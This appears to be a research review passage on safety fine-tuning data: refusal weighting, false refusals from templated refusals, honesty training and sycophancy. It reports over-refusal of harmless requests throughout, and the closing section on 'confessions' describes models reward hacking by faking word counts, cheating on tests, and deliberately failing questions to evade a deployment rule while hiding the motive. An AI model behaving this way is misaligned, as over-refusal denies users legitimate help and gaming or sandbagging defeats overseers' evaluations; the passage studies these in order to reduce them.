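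Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data while fine-tuning on mathematics. Increasing the number of randomly chosen BeaverTails examples made the models less safe. A small amount of Aegis data sharply reduced violations, but larger amounts sometimes raised them again. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models had overfitted to a few kinds of risk. False refusals on XSTest generally rose whenever safety improved. In the 1% comparison, accuracy on the seven tasks mostly stayed within about two points, so it was a poor indicator of changes in safety.

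### Dividing safety data among rare categories

A safety dataset can have the right overall weight and still contain too few examples of a particular kind of request. Balancing the categories is one remedy, and in Zhang and colleagues' experiments it worked better than random sampling for both models in the table. But balancing gives every category the same number of examples, even if the model already handles some categories well.

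*DataRx* instead looks for requests on which the model's own answer falls furthest short of a refusal. It compares the model's internal activity on a request and answer, *d*, with its average activity on 100 known refusals and on 100 known harmful answers:

R(*d*) = average over layers of [similarity to refusals − similarity to harmful answers]

score = R(request with reference refusal) − R(request with the model's own answer)

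If the model already refuses a request, the two terms are close and the score is low. The method therefore selects examples of behaviour the model lacks, and rare categories benefit only if the model handles them badly. Including the second term improves the selection. When Zhang and colleagues chose 100 Aegis examples using only the first term, Llama's violation rate was 3.4%, compared with 0.7% using the full score. For BeaverTails, the rates were 6.7% and 3.2%.

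Li, Yu and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, such as one for loopholes in the law. To cover a wide range of safety-related features, they repeatedly picked the request that added the most new ones per word. Choosing 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples this way gave an average violation rate of 8.9%, compared with 13.1% for a random 1,200. Long jailbreak prompts activate many features, so without the per-word adjustment the method favoured them, and the violation rate on one test of simple harmful requests rose from 0.6% to 5.8%.

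Automatic data generation can remove difficult cases without the developer noticing. In *Safety for Whom?*, the researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful political requests and used its refusals as training data. A single attempt produced no acceptable refusal for 20% of the requests, and a standard pipeline would have dropped them. Those requests may have been among the most useful examples, because Zhang and colleagues found that models learn most from requests they currently answer unsafely. Retrying with stronger instructions reduced the share without an acceptable refusal to 0.2%.

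Safety examples can also miss some forms of request. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, a model trained on safety examples phrased as questions, such as how to break into a house, still complied more often with instructions, such as to write a guide to breaking into a house, than with questions. Training on an equal mix of questions and instructions worked better than training on questions alone.

Some categories need an answer other than a refusal, and adding more ordinary refusals could make the model handle them worse. Manacá's third version wrongly refused people who wanted to help a friend in crisis. The team repeated its best examples of crisis support and raised the number of helpful answers from 145 to 280, leaving the refusals and generic data unchanged. False refusals fell from 8 to 4 of 34, while refusals of harmful requests went from 14 to 15 of 16. This is one of the few cases where developers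 upsampled a rare category of real safety data, and it seems to have worked. But the result rests on four test requests, and the change combined repetition with a larger share of helpful answers.

OpenAI had dealt with a similar problem earlier. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that some human annotators preferred answers to messages about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline, which would not help users elsewhere. The team wrote separate rules for three kinds of answer:

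- For most harmful requests, a hard refusal gives a brief apology and says that the model can't help.
- For requests about self-harm methods, a soft refusal acknowledges the person's emotional state but still declines to give the methods.
- For borderline and ordinary requests, the model should simply help.

During reinforcement learning, another language model checked whether short statements about each answer were true, such as that it criticised the user, and the training process added a weighted sum of the results to the usual reward. The 6,700 safety-related conversations included borderline and ordinary requests. On a score combining safety and usefulness, the rule-based model reached 97.1 and a model trained only to be helpful reached 95.8. A model trained on human safety feedback scored lower than both, at 91.7, because it had become overcautious.

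A developer may also want the model to refuse some requests in a category and answer others. *Safety for Whom?* tested this with 1,539 pairs of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless. After training on about 32,000 refusals, the model wrongly refused 33% of the harmless requests. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data cut this to 4%.

The model refused 88% of harmful requests, down from 92%. It made about 443 fewer false refusals but failed to refuse about 64 more harmful requests. That may be a good trade for requests about political persuasion, but it would be a bad one for requests about building weapons.

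## Templated responses and lack of variety

The wording of refusals in the training data can affect how often a model refuses harmless requests as much as the number of refusals does. If every refusal opens with the same sentence, a model can learn to produce that sentence whenever a request contains a word like "shoot" or "kill", and giving the refusals more weight strengthens this tendency. Rewording the stock sentence helps only some models. Paraphrases of the same few requests may also act much like repeats, though the evidence for this comes mostly from web text, whereas the evidence on fixed wording comes from real refusals.

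### How a word becomes a cue for refusal

The earlier calculation for borderline examples also applies to a single word. Suppose "shoot" appears in 20 refusals in the fine-tuning data and in 5 helpful answers, such as advice on photography. If the developer quadruples the weight on refusals, the odds of refusing rise from 20:5 to 80:5. For a model that relies only on this word, the refusal rate that minimizes training loss therefore rises from 80% to 94%. The effect is the same whether the weight comes from repetition, loss weighting or new refusals that use the word equally often.

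A stock opening makes this shortcut easier to learn, because the model only has to learn when to use it. If a refusal instead begins by explaining why shooting someone is a crime, the model needs the content of the request to predict even the opening words.

Harmless parts of a harmful request can also become cues for refusal. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which rarely refused anything, on harmful requests paired with refusals. They then used GPT-4o to remove the harm from the same requests and keep everything else. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. Further rewrites moved gradually away from the original wording.

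The training used loss weighting, which multiplied the loss on refusals by α and the loss on ordinary instructions by 1 − α. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless rewrites.

| Harmless rewrite | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm removed, other wording kept | 4% | 71% | 100% |
| Light paraphrase | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| Some details dropped | 3% | 64% | 100% |
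| General restatement | 2% | 45% | 96% |

Even at the lower weight, the model refused almost half of the general restatements, which shared few words with the training requests. At full weight (α = 1), it refused nearly all of them. But full weight removes the ordinary instructions from training, so the comparison doesn't show the effect of a modest increase.

Adding about 22,000 ordinary instructions to the mixture did not stop the model from refusing harmless requests. It refused 96% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K and nearly all of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard set. When Xue and colleagues replaced those instructions with 248 harmless examples built from the harmful training requests, the two refusal rates fell to 1% and 59%. The OR-Bench rate was still far above the 17% measured before training. Compliance with harmful requests on one test rose from 1% to 8%.

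### The same refusals in different forms

Kim and Kim tested the wording of refusals directly. They fine-tuned four base models for ten passes over 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 safety examples, giving the safety examples a weight of 20%. The safety examples came from the *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* dataset, in which 89% of responses contain a stock refusal followed by a reason.

Another model edited the 256 responses into several forms, leaving the requests unchanged. The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B answered after training on each form. The first results column covers harmless XSTest prompts, so the false refusal rate is 100% minus the figure shown. The last two columns show violation rates on two sets of harmful requests.

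| Form of the safety responses | Harmless, XSTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock sentence, then reason | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason, then stock sentence | 60% | 2% | 4% |
| Stock sentence only | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| One of 15 stock sentences, then reason | 55% | 2% | 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
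| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 3% | 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested action | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Removing the stock sentence cut false refusals from 61% to 29%. Naming the action, for example by writing that "counterfeiting money" is illegal instead of "this kind of behavior", cut them to 20%. Reasons shortened to a single sentence, about as long as the stock refusals, did as well as full ones, so length doesn't explain the difference.

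The measured loss of safety was small and may be partly an artefact of the judge. When models were trained on reasons only, the violation rate on MaliciousInstruct rose from 2% to 6% with a Llama model as judge, but was 2% with GPT-5.1 as judge. The Llama judge may have mistaken some explanations without an "I can't" for compliance. The reason-only models were about as resistant to jailbreaks as those trained on both parts.

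The most surprising result came from "Thank you for asking!", a phrase that contains no refusal. Putting it in front of every reason lowered compliance with harmless prompts by 27 points in Llama and by 11 to 20 points in the other three models, probably because the phrase appeared only in the safety responses and so distinguished them as clearly as an apology would.

The size of these gaps depends on the definition of refusal. The judge for harmless prompts counted any reply with an apology or disclaimer as a refusal, even if it went on to help. For example, a reply that apologised for not having a body and then explained how to shoot a goal in football would count as a refusal. This standard penalises models trained to open with an apology, so part of the gap could reflect differences in phrasing rather than in how often the models help. Kim and Kim found close agreement between the judge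 and human raters, but they checked only answers from a model trained on reasons alone.

### Evidence that the model relies on single words

Measurements by Kim and Kim support the idea of a shortcut. Training with stock sentences made Llama more certain how to begin its answers, mainly when a request sounded dangerous. Kim and Kim calculated the entropy of the first word of each answer, which is lower when the model is more certain. On harmful prompts, the average was 0.04 nats after training with stock sentences and 1.11 without them. On harmless XSTest prompts, which sound dangerous, the averages were 0.25 and 0.84. On ordinary prompts they were much closer, at 0.62 and 0.76.

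They then blanked out one word of the prompt at a time to see which words affected this certainty most. In the model trained with stock sentences, risky words mattered most in 61% of the XSTest prompts they inspected, and words that carried the meaning of the request mattered most in 9%. In the model trained on reasons alone, words that carried the meaning mattered most in 99%.

Another experiment varied which words went with the stock refusal. Each of the 256 training requests featured "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot", with about 51 requests per word. For each word, Kim and Kim trained a model on responses that opened with the stock refusal only if the request contained that word. They tested every model on 50 harmless prompts per word.

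The "shoot" model's compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell to 72%, while the other four models stayed at 88% or above. Compared with training on reasons alone, compliance fell by about 17 points on the chosen word and about 6 points on the others, averaged over all five words and four base models. About 51 stock refusals were therefore enough to make a model refuse more often on a particular word, with a smaller effect on the other words. Each word had 50 prompts, so one changed answer moves a rate by 2 points, and the average is more reliable than any single result.

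### More weight does the most harm to bare stock refusals

Kim and Kim also raised the number of safety examples from 256 to 512, 1,024 and 2,048, while keeping the number of ordinary instructions at 1,024 and the repetition count at 10. This raised the safety examples' weight from 20% to 33%, 50% and 67%. Each cell below gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered at those four weights, in order.

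| Model | Stock sentence only | Stock sentence and reason | Reason only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48, 32, 24, 16% | 39, 37, 36, 35% | 71, 75, 71, 70% |
| Mistral-7B | 56, 48, 43, 41% | 49, 48, 47, 43% | 75, 71, 71, 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50, 40, 42, 40% | 44, 34, 43, 42% | 68, 68, 60, 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31, 28, 24, 20% | 37, 39, 36, 34% | 65, 66, 55, 54% |

For Llama, the wording of the responses determined whether a higher weight did any harm. Compliance fell by two thirds with stock sentences alone but hardly changed with reasons alone. With reasons alone, the extra examples also cut the violation rate on MaliciousInstruct from 6% to zero, so Llama became safer with almost no increase in false refusals.

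The results are less consistent in the other models. Reason-only training always gave the fewest false refusals, but compliance still fell at higher weights, by 8 points in Gemma and 11 in Qwen. Qwen also lost 11 points with stock sentences alone. Giving reasons therefore lowers the rate of false refusals but does not always limit the drop in compliance at higher weights.

In the middle column, responses with both parts started with poor scores but lost only 2 to 6 points as their weight more than tripled, which also complicates the idea that templates get steadily worse with weight. A bare stock refusal is the same whatever the user asked, so more copies may teach the model little except to refuse. When a reason follows the refusal, the model still has to learn something about each request.

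This effect comes from weight, not repetition, because Kim and Kim trained on every example ten times at every weight.

### When paraphrases act like repeats

A developer can avoid exact repeats by having a model paraphrase the same refusals or stories many times. But Chudnovsky and colleagues point out that removing exact duplicates from a corpus still leaves paraphrased templates and other near-duplicates. They cite *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) on the effect of examples that share a meaning, as do Li and colleagues.

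Kazdan and colleagues tested whether two texts with the same meaning push a model's parameters in the same direction. They took 1,000 educational web pages and altered them by translating them into Chinese, French or German, or by dropping words, swapping characters or changing capitalization. They then compared the update each original would cause with the update from its altered version.

In weak models, the training updates from a page and its translation were often no more alike than those from two unrelated English pages, because the updates mainly reflected surface features such as language and capitalisation. In more capable models, updates from pages with the same meaning were consistently more alike than those from unrelated pages, and larger models showed this earlier in training. Text that looks varied to a small model may therefore be partly redundant for a large one.

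They summarise this as an effective number of examples:

*n*_eff = *n* / (1 + ρ × (*n* − 1) / *K*)

Here *n* is the number of texts, *K* is the number of distinct meanings among them, and ρ is the share of the training signal common to texts with the same meaning. If ρ is 0, every paraphrase counts as a new example. Otherwise the effective number of examples levels off near *K*/ρ, however many paraphrases the developer adds. ρ grows with capability, so this limit is lower for more capable models.

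The formula could explain why Tice and colleagues' models stopped improving early in midtraining. The models trained on roughly 7.5 million documents about 2,671 scenarios. If each scenario counts as one meaning and ρ is only 0.1, those documents are equivalent to at most about 27,000 independent ones. This is a rough guess, because two stories about the same dilemma can differ in many ways, and nobody has measured ρ for such documents.

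There is also no direct evidence that paraphrases damage a model. Li and colleagues cite Kazdan and colleagues as showing that semantic duplication can cause overfitting, but those experiments repeated exact copies. Kazdan and colleagues could not train models large enough to recognise shared meaning, so they used exact copies as a worst-case substitute. Drawing repeatedly from a limited pool of documents did little harm to the smallest models, at 34 million parameters, and increasingly more to larger ones, up to 344 million.

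### How far rewriting helps

The simplest remedy is to vary the stock refusal sentence. Kim and Kim replaced it with 15 versions, some formal, some terse and some sympathetic, and kept the reasons. Compliance with harmless prompts rose by 16 points in Llama, 14 in Mistral and only 6 in Qwen, and did not rise in Gemma. The 15 versions were still a template, and all four models did worse with them than with the sentence deleted and only the reasons left. The violation rate on AdvBench also rose from 1% to 10% in Mistral and from 1% to 6% in Gemma.

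Paraphrasing has a clearer benefit for facts, as the Hubble experiments with paraphrased biographies showed. It therefore probably helps more with a rare-domain fact that users may ask about in many ways than with a refusal.

An easier way to disrupt memorisation is to replace random tokens in the repeated text. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) tested this on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text, repeated 32 times with no other data. With replacement, the validation loss of a 134-million-parameter model rose 1.58 nats above its lowest point, compared with 2.83 without it. The lowest loss improved only slightly, from 4.97 to 4.84, so replacement mostly limited the damage from too many passes. Each result comes from a single run, and the method would be risky for refusals, where changing one word can reverse the meaning.

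More variety is not worth having if the new text is much worse. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over strictly filtered web data can beat one pass over the ten-times-larger collection it was filtered from. A developer who dilutes 500 carefully checked refusals with thousands of careless ones could similarly end up with a worse model, although the experiment measured general pretraining, not safety.

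Using one model to write every example probably limits variety in ways that are hard to see in any single example. Kazdan and colleagues measured how closely each document in a collection resembled its nearest neighbour. In ordinary web text, once the collection was large enough, close matches became much more common than the trend in smaller collections predicted. In a corpus of 44 million synthetic documents, this happened at about a tenth of that size.

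No experiment has compared one generator with several while keeping the amount of safety data fixed, and using a single generator isn't always a disadvantage. In *Safety for Whom?*, Qwen3-8B made fewer false refusals when trained on helpful answers it had written itself than when trained on another model's. The material the generator starts from may matter more. Maini and colleagues' method turns different web pages into refusals, so each starts from its own subject, whereas asking a model for thousands of refusals from the same short prompt is likely to produce the same few scenarios and openings.

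### 500 refusals eight times or 4,000 once

Suppose a developer has 16,000 ordinary instructions and can add either 500 refusals shown eight times each or 4,000 different refusals shown once each. Either way, refusals make up 20% of the examples the model trains on, and only the number of repetitions differs.

If all the refusals open with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", the model trains on that sentence 4,000 times in both cases. The larger set has varied requests, but its responses still share the same opening, which is the part Kim and Kim found most harmful.

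The 4,000 refusals may also be less varied than they seem. Suppose the developer made them by paraphrasing 500 originals, with eight versions of each. The formula from Kazdan and colleagues then becomes 4,000 / (1 + 7ρ). If ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 2,350 independent refusals. At 0.5 they are worth about 890, and at 0.9 about 550, barely more than the 500 originals. Paraphrasing would help less with a more capable model.

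The table lists what the evidence predicts for the two sets. No experiment has compared them directly on refusals.

| Prediction | Closest evidence | Tested on refusals? |
|---|---|---|
| The model reproduces more training text exactly after eight passes | Duplicated web text and biographies | No |
| A shared stock sentence causes many false refusals in both sets | Kim and Kim, at ten passes | Partly: the wording varied but not the number of passes |
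| 4,000 different requests give better safety than 500 | Samples of the TRIDENT datasets | Partly: little gain beyond 2,400 examples |
| 4,000 different requests attach refusal to more innocent phrases | Xue and colleagues | Partly: they did not vary the number of requests |

The last two predictions imply a tradeoff. Training on more kinds of harmful request should help the model recognise new ones, but each kind also contains innocent wording that the model may learn to refuse. The developer could offset this by adding harmless versions of the same requests.

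In one experiment, repeating a small set of reasoning data worked much better than training once on a larger set. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned Olmo3-7B on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. With the same number of training steps, training on 800 solutions eight times gave an average score of 25% on three difficult tests, compared with 11% for training on 6,400 solutions once. In related runs, the gains from repetition stopped once the model could predict nearly every token of its training solutions.

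This benefit of repetition probably doesn't carry over to refusals. Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers. It completed 24% of them after one pass over a large dataset, compared with 89% after 32 passes over a small one. Refusals are short, so a model has little to gain from learning to finish them. Training on solutions with wrong final answers also worked about as well as training on correct ones, which suggests that repetition mainly taught the form of a long solution. The form of a refusal is easy to learn, and a model that learns it too well gives templated responses.

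Character traits are closer to what safety documents are meant to teach. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which different kinds of human helpers had different harmless traits. The model tended to pick up the trait of helpers from elite universities, whether it trained on 7,216 stories once or 2,800 stories three times. After three passes, it showed that trait 65% of the time and the other trait 23% of the time. When the learning rate was five times higher on the larger set, it showed neither trait clearly more often than the other. For this behaviour, a few repeats of a varied set did no obvious harm, and the learning rate mattered more.

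## Honesty demonstrations and admissions of ignorance

A model trained to say "I don't know" gives fewer wrong answers, but it also declines questions it could have answered, more than 40% of them in one experiment. The share of these admissions in the training mixture matters, but only one of the experiments below varied it directly, and that experiment concerned missing documents, not gaps in the model's knowledge.

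### Why the right answer depends on the model

People decide which requests are harmful, so a developer can use the same refusal to train any model. But models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, as Yang, Chern and colleagues point out in *Alignment for Honesty* (2023), so an admission of ignorance that is accurate for one model may be inaccurate for another.

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on about 79,000 trivia questions, each labelled as known or unknown. They based the labels either on Llama 2's own answers or on those of another model of the same size, to test the effect of labels that reflect a different model's knowledge. The table divides the trained model's responses to the test questions into four groups.

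| Source of the labels | Correct answers | Correct admissions | Needless admissions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 itself | 29% | 46% | 19% | 6% |
| Mistral | 18% | 51% | 28% | 3% |
| Baichuan 2 | 9% | 53% | 36% | 2% |

By the paper's standard, Llama 2 could answer 45% of the test questions before this training. It needlessly declined about 43% of those questions after training on its own labels, and about 81% after training on Baichuan 2's. The other models' labels also included a larger share of admissions of ignorance, which could explain some of the harm, rather than the mismatch between the labels and what Llama 2 could answer.

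Honesty labels can also become wrong as a model learns. An "I don't know" that is true early in pretraining may be false by the end, which makes this kind of data hard to use before fine-tuning.

### How developers build the data

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) used the simplest method in *R-Tuning*. The model answers each training question once, and the question counts as known if the answer is right. They then wrote the training replies in two ways. One replaces the answer to each unknown question with a phrase such as "It is not known". The other keeps every correct answer and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure". The second way preserves the factual content of the data and lets a developer decide later how confident the model must be before users see its answer.

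A single answer can be right by luck, so Cheng and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and counted the question as known only if all ten were right. They then trained the model to give one of its own correct answers to each known question, and to respond to every other question with a fixed sentence saying that the question was beyond its knowledge.

This threshold also sets the share of admissions in the training data. When Cheng and colleagues raised it, more questions counted as unknown, and the trained model gave fewer correct answers and more correct admissions. They prefer a high threshold because the total of the two kept rising. But their scoring favours cautious models, because at the highest threshold, declining a question counts as truthful even if the model gets it right nine times out of ten.

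Yang and colleagues used a much lower threshold in their basic method, counting a question as known if at least one of ten answers was right. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on 8,000 trivia questions, about a quarter of which it probably couldn't answer. After training, the model declined 10% of the test questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 43% in the other experiment. Training on a smaller share of admissions of ignorance would lower this rate, but differences in the models and training may also explain some of the gap.

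They also tried more detailed labels. The table compares the methods on trivia questions. The "wrong" column leaves out questions that the model learned to answer correctly.

| Method | Previously wrong, now declined | Previously correct, now declined | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| Prompt that permits "I don't know" | 34% | 13% | 65% |
| Known or unknown | 48% | 10% | 71% |
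| Known answers prefaced with confidence in words | 59% | 11% | 73% |
| One example for each of the ten answers | 68% | 16% | 69% |

The last method replaces only the wrong answers with "I don't know". If the model gets a question right seven times out of ten, it trains on seven correct answers and three admissions. A model that fits this data perfectly will decline each question as often as it would have got it wrong. In the tests, the model always gave its most likely response, so it should have declined whenever it was wrong more than about half the time. The basic method labels a question unknown only after ten failures, which may be why it led to fewer admissions of both kinds.

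Leaving out admissions of ignorance altogether also made the model less accurate. When Yang and colleagues trained it on the correct answers to all 8,000 questions, including those it didn't know, its accuracy on a set of easy questions fell from 100% to 88%. With the honesty methods, it fell only to about 96%. They suspect that training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge teaches it to make things up. The honesty training barely affected other tasks, such as summarising and creative writing, where GPT-4's average rating of the responses fell from 8.62 to no lower than 8.56 out of 10.

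*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* uses a newer form of loss weighting. It scales the training signal for each example by how often the model already answers the question correctly, instead of applying one multiplier to the whole dataset.

### Reducing needless admissions

Cheng and colleagues recovered many of the lost answers by adding a second training step that used pairs of better and worse responses. The pairs trained the model to prefer a correct answer over an admission of ignorance on questions it could answer, and an admission over a wrong answer on questions it couldn't. On the trivia test, correct answers rose from 29% to 39% and correct admissions fell from 46% to 39%, so their combined total improved. That total fell by about three points on questions from a different source, fewer of which the model could answer.

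Larger models made fewer needless admissions of ignorance, with a rate of 19% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 70-billion-parameter one. Safety refusals usually followed the opposite pattern, with larger models refusing more harmless requests than smaller ones trained on the same examples. For admissions of ignorance, each model had its own labels, and the larger models had fewer admissions in their training data because they could answer more of the questions.

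Validation loss was a poor guide to how many passes to train for. Cheng and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter model for ten passes and kept the final version, because the version with the lowest validation loss tended to decline many questions it could answer.

### When most of the training questions are unknown

In *R-Tuning*, the share of training examples that admit ignorance depends on how often the model fails the training questions, so a weak model on a hard subject gets a very high share. The table shows results for the method that replaces answers with admissions. ParaRel tests simple facts, such as someone's nationality. The column for all questions is calculated from the previous two columns.

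| Model and test | Accuracy before training | Questions answered after training | Accuracy on those answered | Correct, of all questions | Correct after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, ParaRel | 36% | 45% | 83% | 37% | 61% |
| LLaMA-7B, ParaRel | 38% | 44% | 86% | 38% | 64% |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 42% | 44% | 87% | 38% | 67% |
| OpenLLaMA-3B, MMLU | 21% | 6% | 22% | 1% | 21% |
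| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 27% | 10% | 46% | 4% | 33% |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 41% | 43% | 57% | 24% | 43% |

LLaMA-7B almost stopped answering MMLU questions. If its accuracy on the training questions was also about 27%, nearly three quarters of its training replies were admissions of ignorance. Wrong labels probably contributed too. Random guessing on MMLU gets about 25% of answers right, so the model must have guessed the answers to most of the questions labelled as known. If it can't tell these questions from the ones labelled unknown, it does best by nearly always admitting ignorance. Sampling several answers per question would have removed many of these wrong labels.

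The models also declined almost all questions with no possible answer, such as one about the lifespan of an invented animal. The version that adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure" declined between 87% and 99% of them. A high rate is less impressive if the model also declines most answerable questions, so a developer needs to measure both. For example, in *Stick to What You Know* (2026), the training method that led to the most refusals on factual questions also led the model to decline substantially more of the unanswerable ones.

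### Calibration

Zhang and colleagues measured average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. This is closely related to calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. On MMLU, LLaMA-13B scored 52% after ordinary fine-tuning and 69% when "I am sure" or "I am unsure" was added to the training answers. But on unfamiliar kinds of ParaRel question, the same change lowered LLaMA-7B's score from 78% to 75%.

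Another version labels the questions without using correct answers. The model answers each question ten times, and the half with the most varied answers are labelled uncertain, so "I am unsure" always makes up 50% of the labels. This generally gave better average precision than the original method. It also improved calibration compared with ordinary fine-tuning where confidence was estimated from repeated answers. But this version changed which questions were labelled uncertain as well as how many, so the results don't show that 50% is a good share. None of these experiments measured calibration at several shares while keeping the labelling method fixed.

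### A direct test of the share

In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained a 12-billion-parameter model to answer bank customers' questions using documents retrieved by a search system. In this setting, "I don't know" means the documents don't contain the answer, so the correct label is the same for every model. They raised the proportion of unanswerable examples from 10% to 30% in steps of two percentage points. The best balance was at 22%, and above 26% the model answered far fewer of the answerable questions.

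The final model answered "I don't know" to 12% of 258 test questions, compared with 4% for the model before training and 20% for GPT-4.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues don't give results for each step of the sweep, so it is hard to judge how much worse the 18% and 26% settings were.

The 22% also seems to be the ratio of unanswerable examples to other examples (17,795 to 80,853), not their share of all the training data, which was 18%. All of the unanswerable examples came in the second of two training stages, where they made up 46% of the data. A developer who wanted to copy this result could reasonably choose 18%, 22% or 46%.

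Training in two stages instead of one made the model refuse less often and more accurately. With all the data in one stage, it declined 46.5% of the test questions, and only 39% of those refusals were correct. With two stages, it declined 13.2%, and 56% of those refusals were correct. But these figures also imply that the one-stage model correctly declined about 47 questions and the two-stage model only about 19, so the two-stage model answered at least 28 questions that the documents couldn't support.

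A model can also answer some questions correctly when the retrieved documents lack the answer. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) therefore bases each training reply on both what the model can answer without the documents and what it retrieves. The labels then depend on the model again, so the best share for the bank's model may not carry over to another model.

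### Knowledge refusals before safety refusals

Many developers want a model to decline both questions it can't answer and requests it shouldn't fulfil. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained three models on both kinds of refusal, in either order or mixed together. The table also shows the models before this training.

| Model and training | MMLU | GSM8K | TriviaQA, correct | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
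|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, before | 63% | 66% | 63% | 26% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 62% | 67% | 57% | 15% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 47% | 35% | 42% | 75% |
| Mixed | 55% | 52% | 38% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 69% | 63% | 45% | 35% |
| Knowledge, then safety | 70% | 70% | 45% | 18% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 61% | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Mixed | 64% | 62% | 40% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 71% | 48% | 68% | 83% |
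| Knowledge, then safety | 70% | 52% | 67% | 32% |
| Safety, then knowledge | 60% | 45% | 44% | 84% |
| Mixed | 62% | 46% | 43% | 36% |

Training on knowledge first preserved general ability and most of the correct answers, and it reduced false refusals. Training on safety first substantially lowered MMLU scores in all three models. Llama suffered the most damage, with its GSM8K score falling by almost half, while the other two models' GSM8K scores fell much less.

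Knowledge training alone raised the share of harmless requests that Llama refused from 26% to 60%. The safety data was designed to discourage unnecessary refusals as well as teach necessary ones, so it could correct this problem if it came after knowledge training. When the safety data came first, no later stage corrected the problem.

The loss of ability is harder to explain. Son and colleagues suggest that safety training followed by knowledge training makes a model answer less often in general. Some of the lost benchmark points could therefore reflect refusals rather than lost knowledge. The experiment used the same two datasets throughout, so it tests the effect of training order but not of how heavily each dataset is weighted.

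Measurements inside the models help explain why the two kinds of training interfere. Son and colleagues wrote 213 sets of closely matched prompts and compared the model's internal activity when it refused with its activity when it answered. The change was similar for safety refusals and knowledge refusals, with a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means the same direction. A classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy. A classifier trained on knowledge refusals detected safety refusals with only 58% to 63% accuracy, not far above chance.

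If safety refusals and admissions of ignorance share a mechanism, the refusals may add to the effective weight of the admissions. A developer who sets the two weights separately could then end up with a model that declines too often, even if each weight looked reasonable alone. None of these experiments varied both weights to test this.

### Training against sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, even when the model has reason to think otherwise. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an early remedy, which trains the model on templated examples where a user gives an opinion about a claim and asks whether the claim is true. The correct reply depends only on whether the claim is true, so the model learns to ignore the opinion.

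The researchers filtered out claims that the model judged wrongly when no one gave an opinion. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, training on that claim could teach it to guess, or to disagree with users regardless of the facts. These examples, like admissions of ignorance, therefore have to match what the particular model knows. Because the examples share a template, the model may also learn to resist opinions only when they come in that form.

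Training for other purposes can counteract honesty demonstrations. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that warmth training also made models more sycophantic. It changed how often they declined to answer, but not in a consistent direction. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model declined 633 of 14,000 medical questions before the training and 50 afterwards, while the number of trivia questions Mistral-small declined rose from 14 to 147. The counts include any reply with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "as an AI", so they are only a rough measure of admitted ignorance. Still, they suggest that the same weight of honesty data could have different effects depending on the rest of the fine-tuning mixture.

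### Training models to report their own misconduct

A model can also be dishonest about what it has done. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu et al., 2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers train models to write a "confession" after finishing a task. In it, the model lists what a good response should have achieved, says whether it achieved those things, and reports any doubts or conflicts. During reinforcement learning, the researchers reward the confession only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got for cheating and can earn another by admitting that it cheated.

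Barak and colleagues argue that honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the tests. Cheating then earns more reward on average than trying to solve the problem. But a model that has cheated can easily show how, and a judge can easily check this. An honest confession earns more on average than a lie if it convinces the judge more often.

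A test of the argument used a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write sentences of specified lengths, and it learned to fool the judge by putting false word counts after its sentences. As training went on, the judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers. The same weak judge graded the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%.

In tests unlike the training tasks, confession training made models more likely to admit bad behaviour when they had behaved badly. When they hadn't, the training changed little, because most confessions were already accurate. Results seemed to get worse on one test, which checked whether models would deliberately fail questions to avoid a rule against deploying any model that scored above 50%. Many models admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to avoid the rule.

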